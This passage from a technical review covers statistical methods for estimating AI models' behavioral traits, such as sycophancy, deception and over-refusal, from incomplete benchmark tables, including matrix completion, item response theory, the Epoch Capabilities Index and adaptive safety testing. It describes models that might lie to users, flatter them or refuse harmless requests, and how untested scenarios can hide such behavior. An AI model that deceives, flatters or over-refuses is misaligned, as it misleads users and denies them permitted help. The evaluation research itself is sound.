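and converts the result back to the original scale. The first three terms form an additive model. The correction allows for models that are better at some kinds of benchmark than at others.

The researchers chose rank 2 because it gave the smallest errors when predicting scores they had hidden. In parts of the table with no gaps, two dimensions also explained more than 90 percent of the variation. This is weaker evidence because most of those parts were tiny, such as 7 models on 10 benchmarks. The first dimension follows general capability. The second dimension separates long-context and coding benchmarks from agentic search and competition mathematics.

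BenchPress predicted hidden known scores with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when each benchmark's mean was used as the prediction. The best regressions were as accurate as BenchPress but made no prediction for about 15 percent of the hidden scores. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress had a median error of 4.4 points.

Half the errors, however, are larger than the median of 4.6 points, and the researchers' 90 percent prediction intervals are about 27 points wide. If the errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 6.9 points. A model that is truly three points better than another would then score below the other's predicted score about a third of the time.

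The ranking results are consistent with this. BenchPress correctly ordered 92.1 percent of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points, and 83.8 percent of all pairs that were not tied. These figures imply that it correctly ordered only about 56 percent of untied pairs less than five points apart, little better than chance. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks.

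Prediction errors affect an average less than they affect single scores. If 5 of the 20 scores in a model's average are predictions with independent errors of this size, they add a standard error of about 0.8 points. If all five errors are in the same direction, because the model is unusual in a way its other scores do not reflect, the average is off by 1.7 points.

Predictions also need some scores from the model itself. The researchers simulated the release of 27 models by training BenchPress only on earlier ones. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the error, because the researchers counted the known scores as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so when ten were known, nearly half of its errors were zero by definition, and its median error was 0.5.

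This does not establish that behavioral traits have low rank. General capability raises scores on nearly every benchmark in the table, but a single tendency may not do the same for sycophancy, deception and over-refusal. The table's one benchmark labeled as safety was the hardest to predict from another benchmark. Its highest correlation was 0.62, with a coding test, compared with a median of 0.97 across benchmarks. Before filling gaps in a behavioral profile this way, an evaluator should hide some of the known scores and measure how well the method recovers them.

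### Correlations from incomplete tables

Smola used 11 tables of benchmark scores to study which few benchmarks to run on a new model so as to predict its scores on the rest. This required correlations between benchmarks, which had to be computed from earlier models, many of which had missing scores. For nearly complete tables, Smola computed the correlation for each pair of benchmarks separately. For the others, Smola used expectation maximization (EM), which starts from rough correlations, predicts the missing scores, re-estimates the correlations from the filled table, and repeats. Each round also adds back the variation that the predicted scores lack, to avoid treating them as measurements.

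The estimated correlations also imply how accurate the predictions should be. The table below compares this expected accuracy with the actual accuracy on held-out models, for predictions using five benchmarks chosen to explain as much variance as possible. Accuracy is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting each benchmark's mean.

| Data | Share filled | Expected R² | Actual R² |
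|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects of a knowledge test | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| MTEB, tests of text-search and similar models | 77% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Nine leaderboards merged | 31% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Early version of the BenchPress table | 34% | 0.76 | −0.09 |

In the last row, the correlations implied that the predictions would be good, but the actual predictions were worse than using the means. Replacing EM with pairwise correlations raised R² there from −0.09 to 0.30, but it made almost no difference on the merged leaderboards. For the selection method Smola recommends, the gain on the BenchPress table could be due to chance, so neither EM nor pairwise correlations is clearly better overall. EM also assumes that scores are missing at random, which Smola considers unlikely because a model's age, provider and popularity affect which benchmarks it is tested on.

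Differences in data and metrics may explain why this result is poor while BenchPress's median error is 4.6 points. The early table was smaller, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and Smola predicted each held-out model's scores from at most five others. R² also depends on squared errors, so a few large misses can lower it sharply with little effect on the median error.

A neural network may predict missing scores better than Smola's formula when tables are sparse. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a network called MatrixFormer only on artificial tables, then applied it to four of Smola's tables without further training. With up to 15 known scores per model, its typical error was 0.91 standard deviations on the early BenchPress table, against 1.18 for Smola's formula, and 0.61 against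 0.72 on the merged leaderboards. The two methods were about equally accurate on MTEB, and MatrixFormer was slightly worse on MMLU. MatrixFormer also gives a range of likely values for each gap, but Saha and colleagues have not yet tested whether those ranges are accurate. Although its training included gaps that depend on the missing values, its error on twelve ordinary datasets was more than twice as large with such gaps as with random ones.

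Smola found that the best benchmarks to run are those that represent many others. The recommended method, facility location, picks benchmarks so that each one left out correlates closely with one that is run. This method was never significantly worse than picking at random or picking the benchmarks hardest to predict from those already chosen, and it was significantly better in about half of the comparisons.

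This is a sensible way to save money on capability tests, but it suits safety tests less well. The method tends to leave out a scenario that correlates with no other, because its score doesn't help predict the other scores, even though they can't be used to predict its score. In a related check on MTEB and the merged leaderboards, Smola chose benchmarks without considering one group of related tests. The chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones did.

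### What a prediction cannot reveal

The main objection to all these methods is that a predicted score is not a measurement. Suppose two models have identical scores in every scenario that both have run, but in the one scenario that neither has run, one would behave well and the other would lie to the user. Any method that uses only the table must give both the same prediction, because the table contains the same information about both. Evaluators often run safety tests to find such differences.

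Predicted scores can have a low average error and still miss the result that matters most. If 49 of 50 models score 0 for deception in a scenario and one scores 9, predicting 0 for every model gives a median error of zero but misses the 9. The models most in need of testing also tend to be the hardest to predict. BenchPress was less accurate when the researchers removed a model's closest peers from the table, and they warn that it cannot reliably predict scores for a model without close peers. When Smola held out whole families of MTEB models, R² was 0.87 for one developer's models and 0.32 for another's.

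More information can make predictions more accurate without making them better evidence. In the BenchPress study, GPT-5.5 also predicted scores from those of similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks and 3.5 points with them. The names let GPT-5.5 draw on what it had learned about each model's reputation. In a behavioral profile, that would mean giving a new model a good honesty score because its developer is known for careful work, even though the model never took the test.

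Predictions are still useful for deciding what to test. BenchPress trained a second model to estimate the error of each prediction, and the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. An evaluator with a limited budget could run the scenarios with the least reliable predictions first. If a measured score is far from its prediction, the transcripts deserve a closer look, since the evaluated model may have behaved in a way its other scores didn't suggest. A published profile should mark any predicted scores and also give the averages without them.

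## Estimating traits with latent variable models

A latent variable model estimates each AI model's underlying trait level from whatever scores exist, whereas the earlier methods average scores, subtract them or predict the missing ones. The estimate accounts for how strongly each scenario provokes the trait, so values for two AI models can be comparable even if they ran different scenarios.

### From a straight line to a curve

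The simplest version is the linear factor model:

score = c(s) + λ(s) × θ(m) + error

Here θ(m) is the trait level of model m, and c(s) is the score that a model with θ = 0 would get in scenario s. The loading, λ(s), is how many points the score rises when θ rises by one. If every loading is 1, this is the additive model from the section on shared scenarios.

Unequal loadings let some scenarios separate models more sharply than others, but they require more data. In the running example, the additive model has six free numbers and the table has eight scores. Free loadings bring the total to nine, so the scores no longer determine a unique answer. Model C could be one unit below A, as it really is, or two units below, and both fit all eight scores exactly. The order C, A, B holds as long as every loading is positive, but the size of the gap between A and C is unknown.

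A straight line also has no floor or ceiling, while real scores do, and many evaluations record only whether a behavior occurred. Item response theory (IRT) therefore uses an S-shaped curve. In the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, the probability that a model shows the behavior is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

On a knowledge test, b is a question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. For sycophancy, b is the trait level at which a model flatters the user half the time, so a scenario that provokes flattery has a lower b than a mild one. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the curve rises around that point. Multiplying out a(θ − b) gives aθ − ab, which Qu and colleagues write as aθ + b, where their b is the easiness and equals −ab in the notation used here.

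Suppose a = 1.5 in two scenarios, with b = 2 for the mild one and b = −1 for the provoking one. When θ rises from 1 to 3, the chance of flattery in the mild scenario rises from 18 to 82 percent. In the provoking scenario it rises only from 95 to just under 100 percent, because a model with θ = 1 already flatters nearly every time. An additive model would predict the same increase in both scenarios.

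For scores with several ordered levels, such as a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, the graded response model uses a separate threshold for each step up the scale.

The 2PL can also rank models differently than their average scores would. As Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on questions with different discrimination. Likewise, a model that flatters in two sharply discriminating scenarios gets a higher θ than one that flatters in two poorly discriminating ones. An evaluator who wants the mean over a fixed set of scenarios should therefore use the fitted curves to predict that mean instead of publishing θ.

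### Why empty cells can stay empty

Fitting the curve means choosing the values of θ, a and b that make the recorded results most probable. If y is 1 when the model flattered the user and 0 when it did not, the quantity to maximize is

log-likelihood = sum over filled cells of [y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)]

An empty cell adds nothing to the likelihood, so the evaluator can leave it empty and still use the AI model's other scores. For factor models, this approach is called full-information maximum likelihood, which Mazza and colleagues recommended over proration.

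Ignoring the empty cells is valid if the scores are missing at random (MAR). Write r for the pattern of filled and empty cells. The probability of everything the evaluator sees is

P(r, seen scores) = sum over possible unseen scores of P(r | seen, unseen) × P(seen, unseen | θ, a, b)

Under MAR, the chance of the pattern does not depend on the unseen scores, so it moves outside the sum:

P(r, seen scores) = P(r | seen) × P(seen | θ, a, b)

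If the process that causes the gaps shares no parameters with the trait model, the first factor does not involve θ, a or b, so maximizing the second factor alone gives the same estimates as maximizing the whole expression.

The analysis must include the scores that determine which others are missing. Consider again the evaluator who runs an expensive sycophancy scenario only on models that score 5 or more on a cheap one. Fitting both scenarios together is valid. If the evaluator drops the cheap scenario's scores, the gaps in the expensive scenario's scores depend on information outside the analysis, and the expensive scenario will seem to provoke more sycophancy than it does.

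The trait model must also be correct. No model below 5 has a score on the expensive scenario, so the fit depends on the relation found above 5 continuing below it. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports that IRT recovers true rankings where averaging fails in sparse tables. Outside language tasks, however, its tests use data simulated from the 2PL, with 8 to 12 systems and 4 to 8 items, so they show how well the method works when its assumptions hold. A later section covers gaps that break the MAR assumption, like those that Qu and colleagues simulated.

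Researchers sometimes drop models with missing scores even when they could leave those cells empty. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL to eight safety benchmarks with 192 models, and noted that its estimates stay on a common scale when models answer different items. But when they studied relationships between the benchmarks, they kept only models with a valid score on every item. This excluded 35 of the 169 models with otherwise complete responses, because of judge failures on one or more items.

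### Fixing the scale

The 2PL depends only on the product a(θ − b), so its scale has no natural zero or unit. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, give the general rule. For any number m and any positive number k, replace

θ with (θ − m)/k, b with (b − m)/k, and a with k × a

and every predicted probability stays the same. An evaluator has to fix two values by choice, for example by setting the models' average trait level to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A sycophancy level of 0 then means average among the models in the table, which may all be very sycophantic.

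In the 2PL, two unconnected groups of models have separate units as well as separate zeros. One scenario that both groups ran is enough to align the units and zeros, because its a and b must be the same in each group. Linking the groups through shared models instead takes at least two models with different trait levels, because a single model's θ fixes a point on the scale but not the size of the unit.

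### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-documented index of this kind in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI. A high value means that a model does well on difficult benchmarks, but the index doesn't measure whether the model flatters or deceives people. Its builders still had to deal with missing scores, as anyone with an incomplete behavioral profile does.

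Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A full table would have had 6,802 scores, so about 81 percent of the cells were empty. Their equation is the 2PL with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation by least squares with a penalty on large values, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

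The current version keeps the curve but changes how the fit handles uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at 140 | At 145 | At 150 | Points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% | about 13 |

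Ten points of capability add 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so averaging the two scores would mix percentage points that represent different amounts of capability.

Actual scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation is

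2 × σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

With σ_b = 0.1, this is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50 percent and 6 points at 90 percent. The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

The fit is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it with the scores. Capability and difficulty have flat priors from −50 to 50 on an internal scale. To fix that scale, the difficulties must sum to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1. The priors for slopes and noise levels are hierarchical, so the fit uses all the benchmarks to estimate how much these values typically vary, and pulls poorly measured ones toward the typical value.

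The result is many sets of plausible values, each covering every model and benchmark. Epoch AI rescales each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then publishes each model's mean with a 90 percent credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two reference models have no interval because their scores are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

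A model enters the index only if it has at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, but then all its scores count. This is stricter than requiring a minimum number of scores of any size, because scores near 0 or 1 carry little information. A model that scores 99 percent on ten easy benchmarks is clearly above their level, but could be slightly or far above it. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well. A deception scenario in which almost no model deceives would cause the same problem, because the data would show that b is high but give little indication of how high.

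The weakest assumption is that one number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A Claude model with mostly coding scores would therefore get an estimate that is too high. The additive model has the same weakness. Credible intervals do not fully account for this error because they are calculated on the assumption that the single-number equation is correct.

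### Safety benchmarks and adaptive testing

Researchers have recently applied IRT to safety tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks, each with scores for 29 to 82 models, counting a safe response as 1. With complete data, the 2PL estimates ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

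The larger benefit comes from leaving most of the table empty on purpose. In adaptive testing, the program estimates a model's trait level after each response and then picks the prompt with the most information at that level:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A prompt is most informative when it has high discrimination and the model has about an even chance of responding safely. Adaptive testing selects prompts on this basis, so each model gets its own set. A model's raw average would mean little, because safer models get harder prompts. The unobserved responses are missing at random (MAR), because each prompt is chosen using earlier responses that the evaluator has.

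On AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts, six prompts per model were enough to produce a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. The Anthropic Red Team benchmark required 51 of its 1,000 prompts. On HarmBench, random prompts worked about as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 after about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had not reached it after 3,000.

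A test can reach a correlation of 0.90 and still put many closely ranked models in the wrong order. Spagliardi and colleagues computed their 0.90 on ten held-out models at a time. If a test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, all five of those pairs would be in the wrong order, but the correlation would still be 0.94. Six prompts can separate safe models from unsafe ones, but a buyer choosing between two similar models needs more.

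The trait estimates also spread out models with nearly perfect scores. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95 percent of the time, but their estimated levels ran from 1.19 to 6.06. This added separation is partly unreliable because estimates near a perfect score depend heavily on very few responses. A model that scores 99.9 percent on 1,000 prompts has given only one unsafe response. If every prompt had a discrimination of 1, the standard error of that model's estimate would be about 1.0, compared with 0.16 for a model that scored 95.7 percent.

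Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models were tested and are not fixed properties of the prompt. They also doubt that safety is a single trait, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in their own suite.

### Traits that can be too low or too high

In the 2PL, more of the trait always makes the scored outcome more likely. This suits a score that should rise with sycophancy, but not a test that records whether the model did the right thing when both extremes are wrong. For example, a user who shares a good but flawed manuscript needs both praise and criticism, so a flattering model and a needlessly harsh one would both fail.

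Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, built a model for such cases. They use the word propensity for a behavioral tendency, and give each test item a band from l to u in which a model is likely to succeed:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

The first curve rises past the lower limit, and the second falls past the upper one. The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The slope a′ is a, increased for narrow bands. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve equals 1 everywhere and the model reduces to the ordinary 2PL.

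One of the paper's examples asks whether a model would prefer $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 or a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. On a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion, the item's band runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, the chance of success is 100 percent at −1, about 54 percent at either limit and about 4 percent at −5 or 3. A reckless model and a timid one can therefore have the same success rate on this item, so telling them apart requires items with different bands.

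The model can also represent items to which a trait is irrelevant. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish "no demand", where an AI model succeeds at any trait level, from "neutral demand", where only a perfectly balanced AI model succeeds. The band for no demand runs from −∞ to +∞, while the band for neutral demand is the single point 0. Both are centered on 0, so they would look the same if an item's demand were recorded as a single number. A script-repair task in which risk preference plays no part has no demand for that trait, while a choice between two nearly equal gambles has neutral demand.

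With an infinite band, P is the same at every trait level, so the item should not change the estimate. An evaluator should still leave it out of the calculation, because the formula gives success a probability of 1, and a model that failed the script repair for lack of skill would have produced an outcome with probability 0. Leaving the item out has the same effect on the estimate as an empty cell, but the recorded band shows why it was left out.

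To test the method, the researchers told twelve AI models to lean toward one side or the other of four propensities, at strengths from −3 to +3. The estimated and instructed levels had a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but for introversion only 4 of the 12 models reached that level. The method can therefore usually detect a strong tendency created by instruction, which is easier than measuring a model's ordinary behavior. Knowing the items' propensity bands also slightly improved predictions of success on unfamiliar benchmarks, raising the chance of correctly ranking a success above a failure by about 2 percentage points.

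GPT-4.1 set each item's band by following a written rubric. This lets researchers estimate one model's propensity without data from others, but errors in the bands carry over into the estimates. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism but not sycophancy, using 8,376 artificial items. Each item is meant to involve only one propensity. The rubrics can also be used to mark which items in an existing benchmark are relevant. When an AI annotator judged the artificial items without seeing their intended bands, it matched both limits of the band exactly for 30.5 percent of items and came within one level on both for 83.2 percent. These figures measure consistency between two AI systems, and Romero and colleagues say there is no true answer to check against.

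### Shrinkage

Many latent variable models assume that trait levels follow a bell curve across AI models, and they pull each estimate toward the average. This pull, called shrinkage, is strongest for the AI models with the fewest scores.

Suppose trait levels have a variance of 1, each score adds noise with a variance of 2, and the scenario levels are known. If a model has n scores, the best estimate of its deviation from the average is

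estimate = observed deviation × n / (n + 2)

For two more invented models, J and K, this gives:

| Model | Scenarios | Observed deviation | Share kept | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| K | 8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

J scores higher than K on sycophancy, but its latent variable estimate is lower. Latent variable estimates are pulled toward the average, as are scores when gaps are filled with scenario means. With filled gaps, the pull depends on the share of scenarios a model has run. In latent variable estimates it depends on the number run, so it fades as the suite grows, even if coverage stays at one half.

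The reversal can be justified. If J and K are random draws from the same population, the estimates 0.7 and 0.8 have the smallest expected squared error, because an extreme average from two scores is more likely to be due to luck than one from eight. But under the same assumptions, J still has a 45 percent chance of being more sycophantic than K, so a published ranking should list them as tied.

Shrinkage is harder to defend when developers control coverage. A developer whose model did badly in two scenarios has little reason to run six more, since shrinkage already discounts the bad result by half. A model with no scores gets the average. Epoch AI's flat prior on capability avoids this pull toward the average, so a model with few scores gets an estimate close to what those scores imply, with a wide interval. For a harmful trait, a flat prior makes it easier to see that a model looks bad but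 has had little testing.

### Differences between groups

Shrinkage does more damage when an evaluator averages the estimates to compare groups, such as the models of two developers. *Biases and Power for Groups Comparison on Subjective Health Measurements* (Hamel, Hardouin and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect by simulating two groups of 50 to 400 patients who answered 5 or 10 yes-or-no questions about their health. The groups' true averages differed by 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations. The simulated answers followed a Rasch model, which is a 2PL with the same discrimination for every question.

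When the fitted model ignored which group a patient belonged to, the estimated difference was always more than 30 percent too small, unless the true difference was zero. With 200 patients per group and a true difference of 0.5, the estimates were:

| Method | 5 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve model that ignores groups | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Bell-curve model with a term for the group | 0.50 | 0.50 |

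The model without a group term pulls everyone's estimated scores toward a common average, which also brings the group averages closer together. Asking more questions reduced this effect, but adding patients did not.

A statistical test on the shrunken estimates still detected a difference about as often as a test on raw totals, because shrinkage had also reduced the spread within groups. This result depends on everyone having answered the same number of questions, and Hamel and colleagues left missing answers for future work. With unequal coverage, shrinkage can even change the order of the groups. Suppose one developer's many models average 1.0 above the mean in two scenarios each, and another's average 0.8 above it in eight. Using the shares from the table of J and K, the averages become 0.5 and 0.64. The reversed order may be the best guess for individual models, but it is wrong for the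 averages of large groups, where the noise in individual models has already canceled out.

The remedy is to include the group in the latent variable model and report the estimated group difference directly. Running an ordinary test on individual estimates from that model does not work. In the simulation, the test found a difference where none existed in 20 to 38 percent of trials, instead of the intended 5 percent. A group term also pulls each AI model's estimate toward its own group's average, so it is better suited to comparing developers than to judging a new AI model with few scores.

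### Too few models

An AI evaluator may have only a few dozen models for calibrating questions, while a test publisher can use thousands of students. Takayama and Shimizu explain that running the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results but does not add an independent test-taker. Even a large set of models can be less varied than it looks. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, of which 869 were distinct, and these covered only 50 combinations of model family and size.

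With few models, discrimination (a) is the hardest value to estimate. If every model above some trait level flatters in a scenario and every model below it does not, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) had only 15 models, and cites a rule of thumb that the 2PL needs at least 200. Its 2PL fit did not converge even with a penalty on extreme discriminations, and the estimated abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1. A model with the same discrimination for every item converged and reproduced the original ranking exactly.

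Using one discrimination throughout is therefore a sensible starting point for a small behavioral profile, though this assumption is rarely exactly true. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who had many more models, rejected it on all eight of their benchmarks. To decide whether to use the 2PL instead, an evaluator can check how much it improves the log-likelihood for each extra parameter. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) gives the thresholds for two common criteria. The Akaike criterion favors the 2PL if the gain is more than 1 per parameter, and the stricter Bayesian criterion does so if the gain is more than half the logarithm of the number of scores, or about 3.5 for 1,000 scores.

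A prior on discrimination is a compromise between making all items' values equal and estimating each one freely. *CalibratedRubric* uses a prior that puts about 95 percent of discriminations between 0.38 and 2.7. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the benefit of similar priors by splitting their models into random halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without priors, only 28 percent remained on the benchmark AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench. With priors, 68 and 76 percent remained. Most of the discrimination that the best items seemed to have without priors was therefore luck, which matters because adaptive testing picks those items.

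Joint maximum likelihood estimates a separate trait level θ for every model along with the scenario parameters a and b. Each new model adds another unknown, so with a fixed number of scenarios, errors in a and b do not disappear however many models the evaluator adds. The usual alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, avoids this problem by averaging over a distribution of trait levels while estimating the scenario parameters. However, it has to assume a shape for that distribution, typically a bell curve, which a mix of a few model families may not follow.

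Scores finer than right or wrong also improve the estimates. Takayama and Shimizu combined right-or-wrong answers with the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. In their simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding models with only right-or-wrong answers. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, but a behavioral judge gives graded scores, and an evaluator loses information by reducing them to safe or unsafe.

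### Repeated runs that resemble each other

The 2PL assumes that, once the trait level and the scenario are given, results are independent. Repeated runs often break this assumption. A model with a 50 percent chance of flattery on paper may in fact flatter every time with one wording of the request and never with another. Results then vary more than independent coin flips would, which statisticians call overdispersion. If runs of the same model in the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, ten of them carry about as much information as 2.7 independent runs:

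10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7

The remedy is a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of the behavior vary around the value that the curve predicts. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, added this to a Rasch model and found that it fit markedly better on both a mathematics contest and a test of tool use. The ranking of the AI agents barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty, making the gaps between agents look far more certain than they were.

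*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software flaws, provides similar evidence. Allowing for overdispersion greatly improved predictions of held-out results, while giving each flaw its own discrimination parameter made no clear difference. An evaluator with repeated runs of a modest number of models may gain more from modeling the noise properly than from using a more flexible curve.

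Neither correction makes up for testing a scenario in only one form. Jo and Wilson observe that benchmark questions usually have a single hand-written phrasing, and that AI models react systematically to wording, settings and context. If one phrasing brings out flattery in a particular model, a hundred runs of it will repeat the error. Five phrasings with twenty runs each would require the same number of runs and show how much the score depends on wording.

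## Whether a trait is the same thing in every scenario

Regression, matrix completion, additive models and latent variable models all assume that an AI model's level of a trait in some scenarios is evidence about its level in others. Available-score averaging makes the same assumption, because it fills each gap with the AI model's own mean. If AI models that flatter people about their essays are no more likely than others to flatter them about their business plans, no formula can recover a missing business-plan score from an essay score.

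The filled cells of a table may not reveal that the premise is false. In the running example, B would have scored 9 in S4, where a user is in tears over a rejected manuscript. Suppose B would have scored 4 instead, because it is frank with people in distress. B's true mean would then be (3 + 5 + 7 + 4) / 4 = 4.75, below A's 5, so A would be more sycophantic. But the eight observed scores are unchanged, so the additive model still predicts 9 for the missing cell and 6 for B's mean.

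What the additive model lacks is an interaction, a term for how a particular model reacts to a particular scenario:

score = model effect + scenario effect + interaction + error

The additive model's perfect fit is not reassuring, because eight scores and six free numbers leave only two checks. B must exceed A by the same amount in S2 and S3, and the differences between the three pairs of models must be consistent with each other. Both conditions hold, but neither involves B's score in S4.

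In a large suite, unrelated interactions mostly cancel out. Suppose a model is missing 25 of 100 scores and its interactions in those scenarios have a standard deviation of 2 points. The resulting error in its mean is about 2 × √25 / 100 = 0.1 points. But if all 25 scenarios involve distressed users, and the model scores 5 points lower than predicted with such users, its mean is off by 1.25 points, the same as in the table of four. An evaluator should therefore check whether the missing scenarios have something in common that the others lack.

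### Reflective traits and formative composites

Whether the premise is plausible depends partly on what kind of quantity the evaluator is estimating. Edwards and Bagozzi call measures reflective when variation in the underlying construct leads to variation in the measures, and formative when the measures cause the construct. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, give equations for both kinds. For a reflective trait,

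score in scenario s = intercept + loading × trait level + error

They point out that "formative" has two meanings. Some formative measures are real causes of something, as divorce and moving house are causes of stress. Others are only the parts of a weighted sum, which is the meaning used here:

composite = w₁ × part₁ + w₂ × part₂ + … + w_T × part_T

This equation has no error term because the composite is defined as the weighted sum of its parts. Whoever builds the composite chooses the weights, and the parts need not relate to the same concept.

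Evaluators usually treat sycophancy as reflective, meaning they assume that a model's tendency to flatter raises its scores wherever flattery is possible. A composite of deception, sycophancy and over-refusal is formative, because it can be used without assuming that one tendency causes all three. Bollen and Bauldry note that factor analysis and item response theory implicitly assume reflective measures.

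If a reflective trait is missing one score, the others are further noisy readings of the same level, so they can stand in for it. If a formative composite is missing a part, the others help only as far as they correlate with it. Suppose a composite gives equal weight to three traits, each with a standard deviation of 2 points across models, and the evaluator predicts a missing deception score from the other two. The composite's error then has a standard deviation of

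(2/3) × √(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in deception that the other two traits explain. This is 0.30 points if R² is 0.8, and 0.67 points if the traits are unrelated. In the second case the composite itself varies between models by only 1.15 points, so the error is more than half as large as the differences it is supposed to measure.

Even a useful correlation between parts may not last. If deception and sycophancy are correlated only because past developers reduced both at once, a model whose developer reduces just one won't fit the pattern.

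Bollen and Bauldry mention a statistical test that can help to tell the two kinds apart. If a single trait causes all the scores, the correlation between any two scenarios is the product of their standardized loadings. Any four scenarios should then satisfy

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄

For example, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, both sides equal 0.30. A composite's parts don't have to follow any such rule. But Bollen and Bauldry stress that knowledge of the subject matters at least as much as these tests.

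A single trait name can cover several different behaviors. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, describes how such benchmarks differ. SycEval challenges a model's answers with scripted objections of four strengths. ELEPHANT tests whether a model excessively protects the user's self-image, and BrokenMath tests whether it is willing to prove false statements. An evaluator who averages the three has a formative composite, so they can't assume that a model that spares people's feelings will also agree to prove a false statement.

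### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether "safety" is one trait. Five of their eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three test over-refusal, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. The researchers fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight trait estimates, and then factor-analyzed the correlations among those estimates.

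One factor explained 47 percent of the variance between models, two explained 69 percent, and three explained 77 percent. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their criteria favored two factors over three, so they consider it firmly established only that at least two are needed.

The sharpest conflict is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusal, and models' levels on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that only look harmful. It correlates with the other two at −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

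These three correlations are enough to work out what happens to a composite when an evaluator leaves out OR-Bench-Hard. The table gives each composite's correlation with willingness to answer harmless requests, assuming standardized scores:

| Composite | Correlation with OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|
| All three benchmarks, equal weights | −0.32 |
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench only | −0.74 |
| Half refusal benchmarks, half OR-Bench-Hard | +0.39 |

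Even the complete composite slightly favors models that over-refuse, because it counts refusal twice. Leaving out OR-Bench-Hard makes this bias much stronger, while giving the two kinds of behavior equal weight reverses it.

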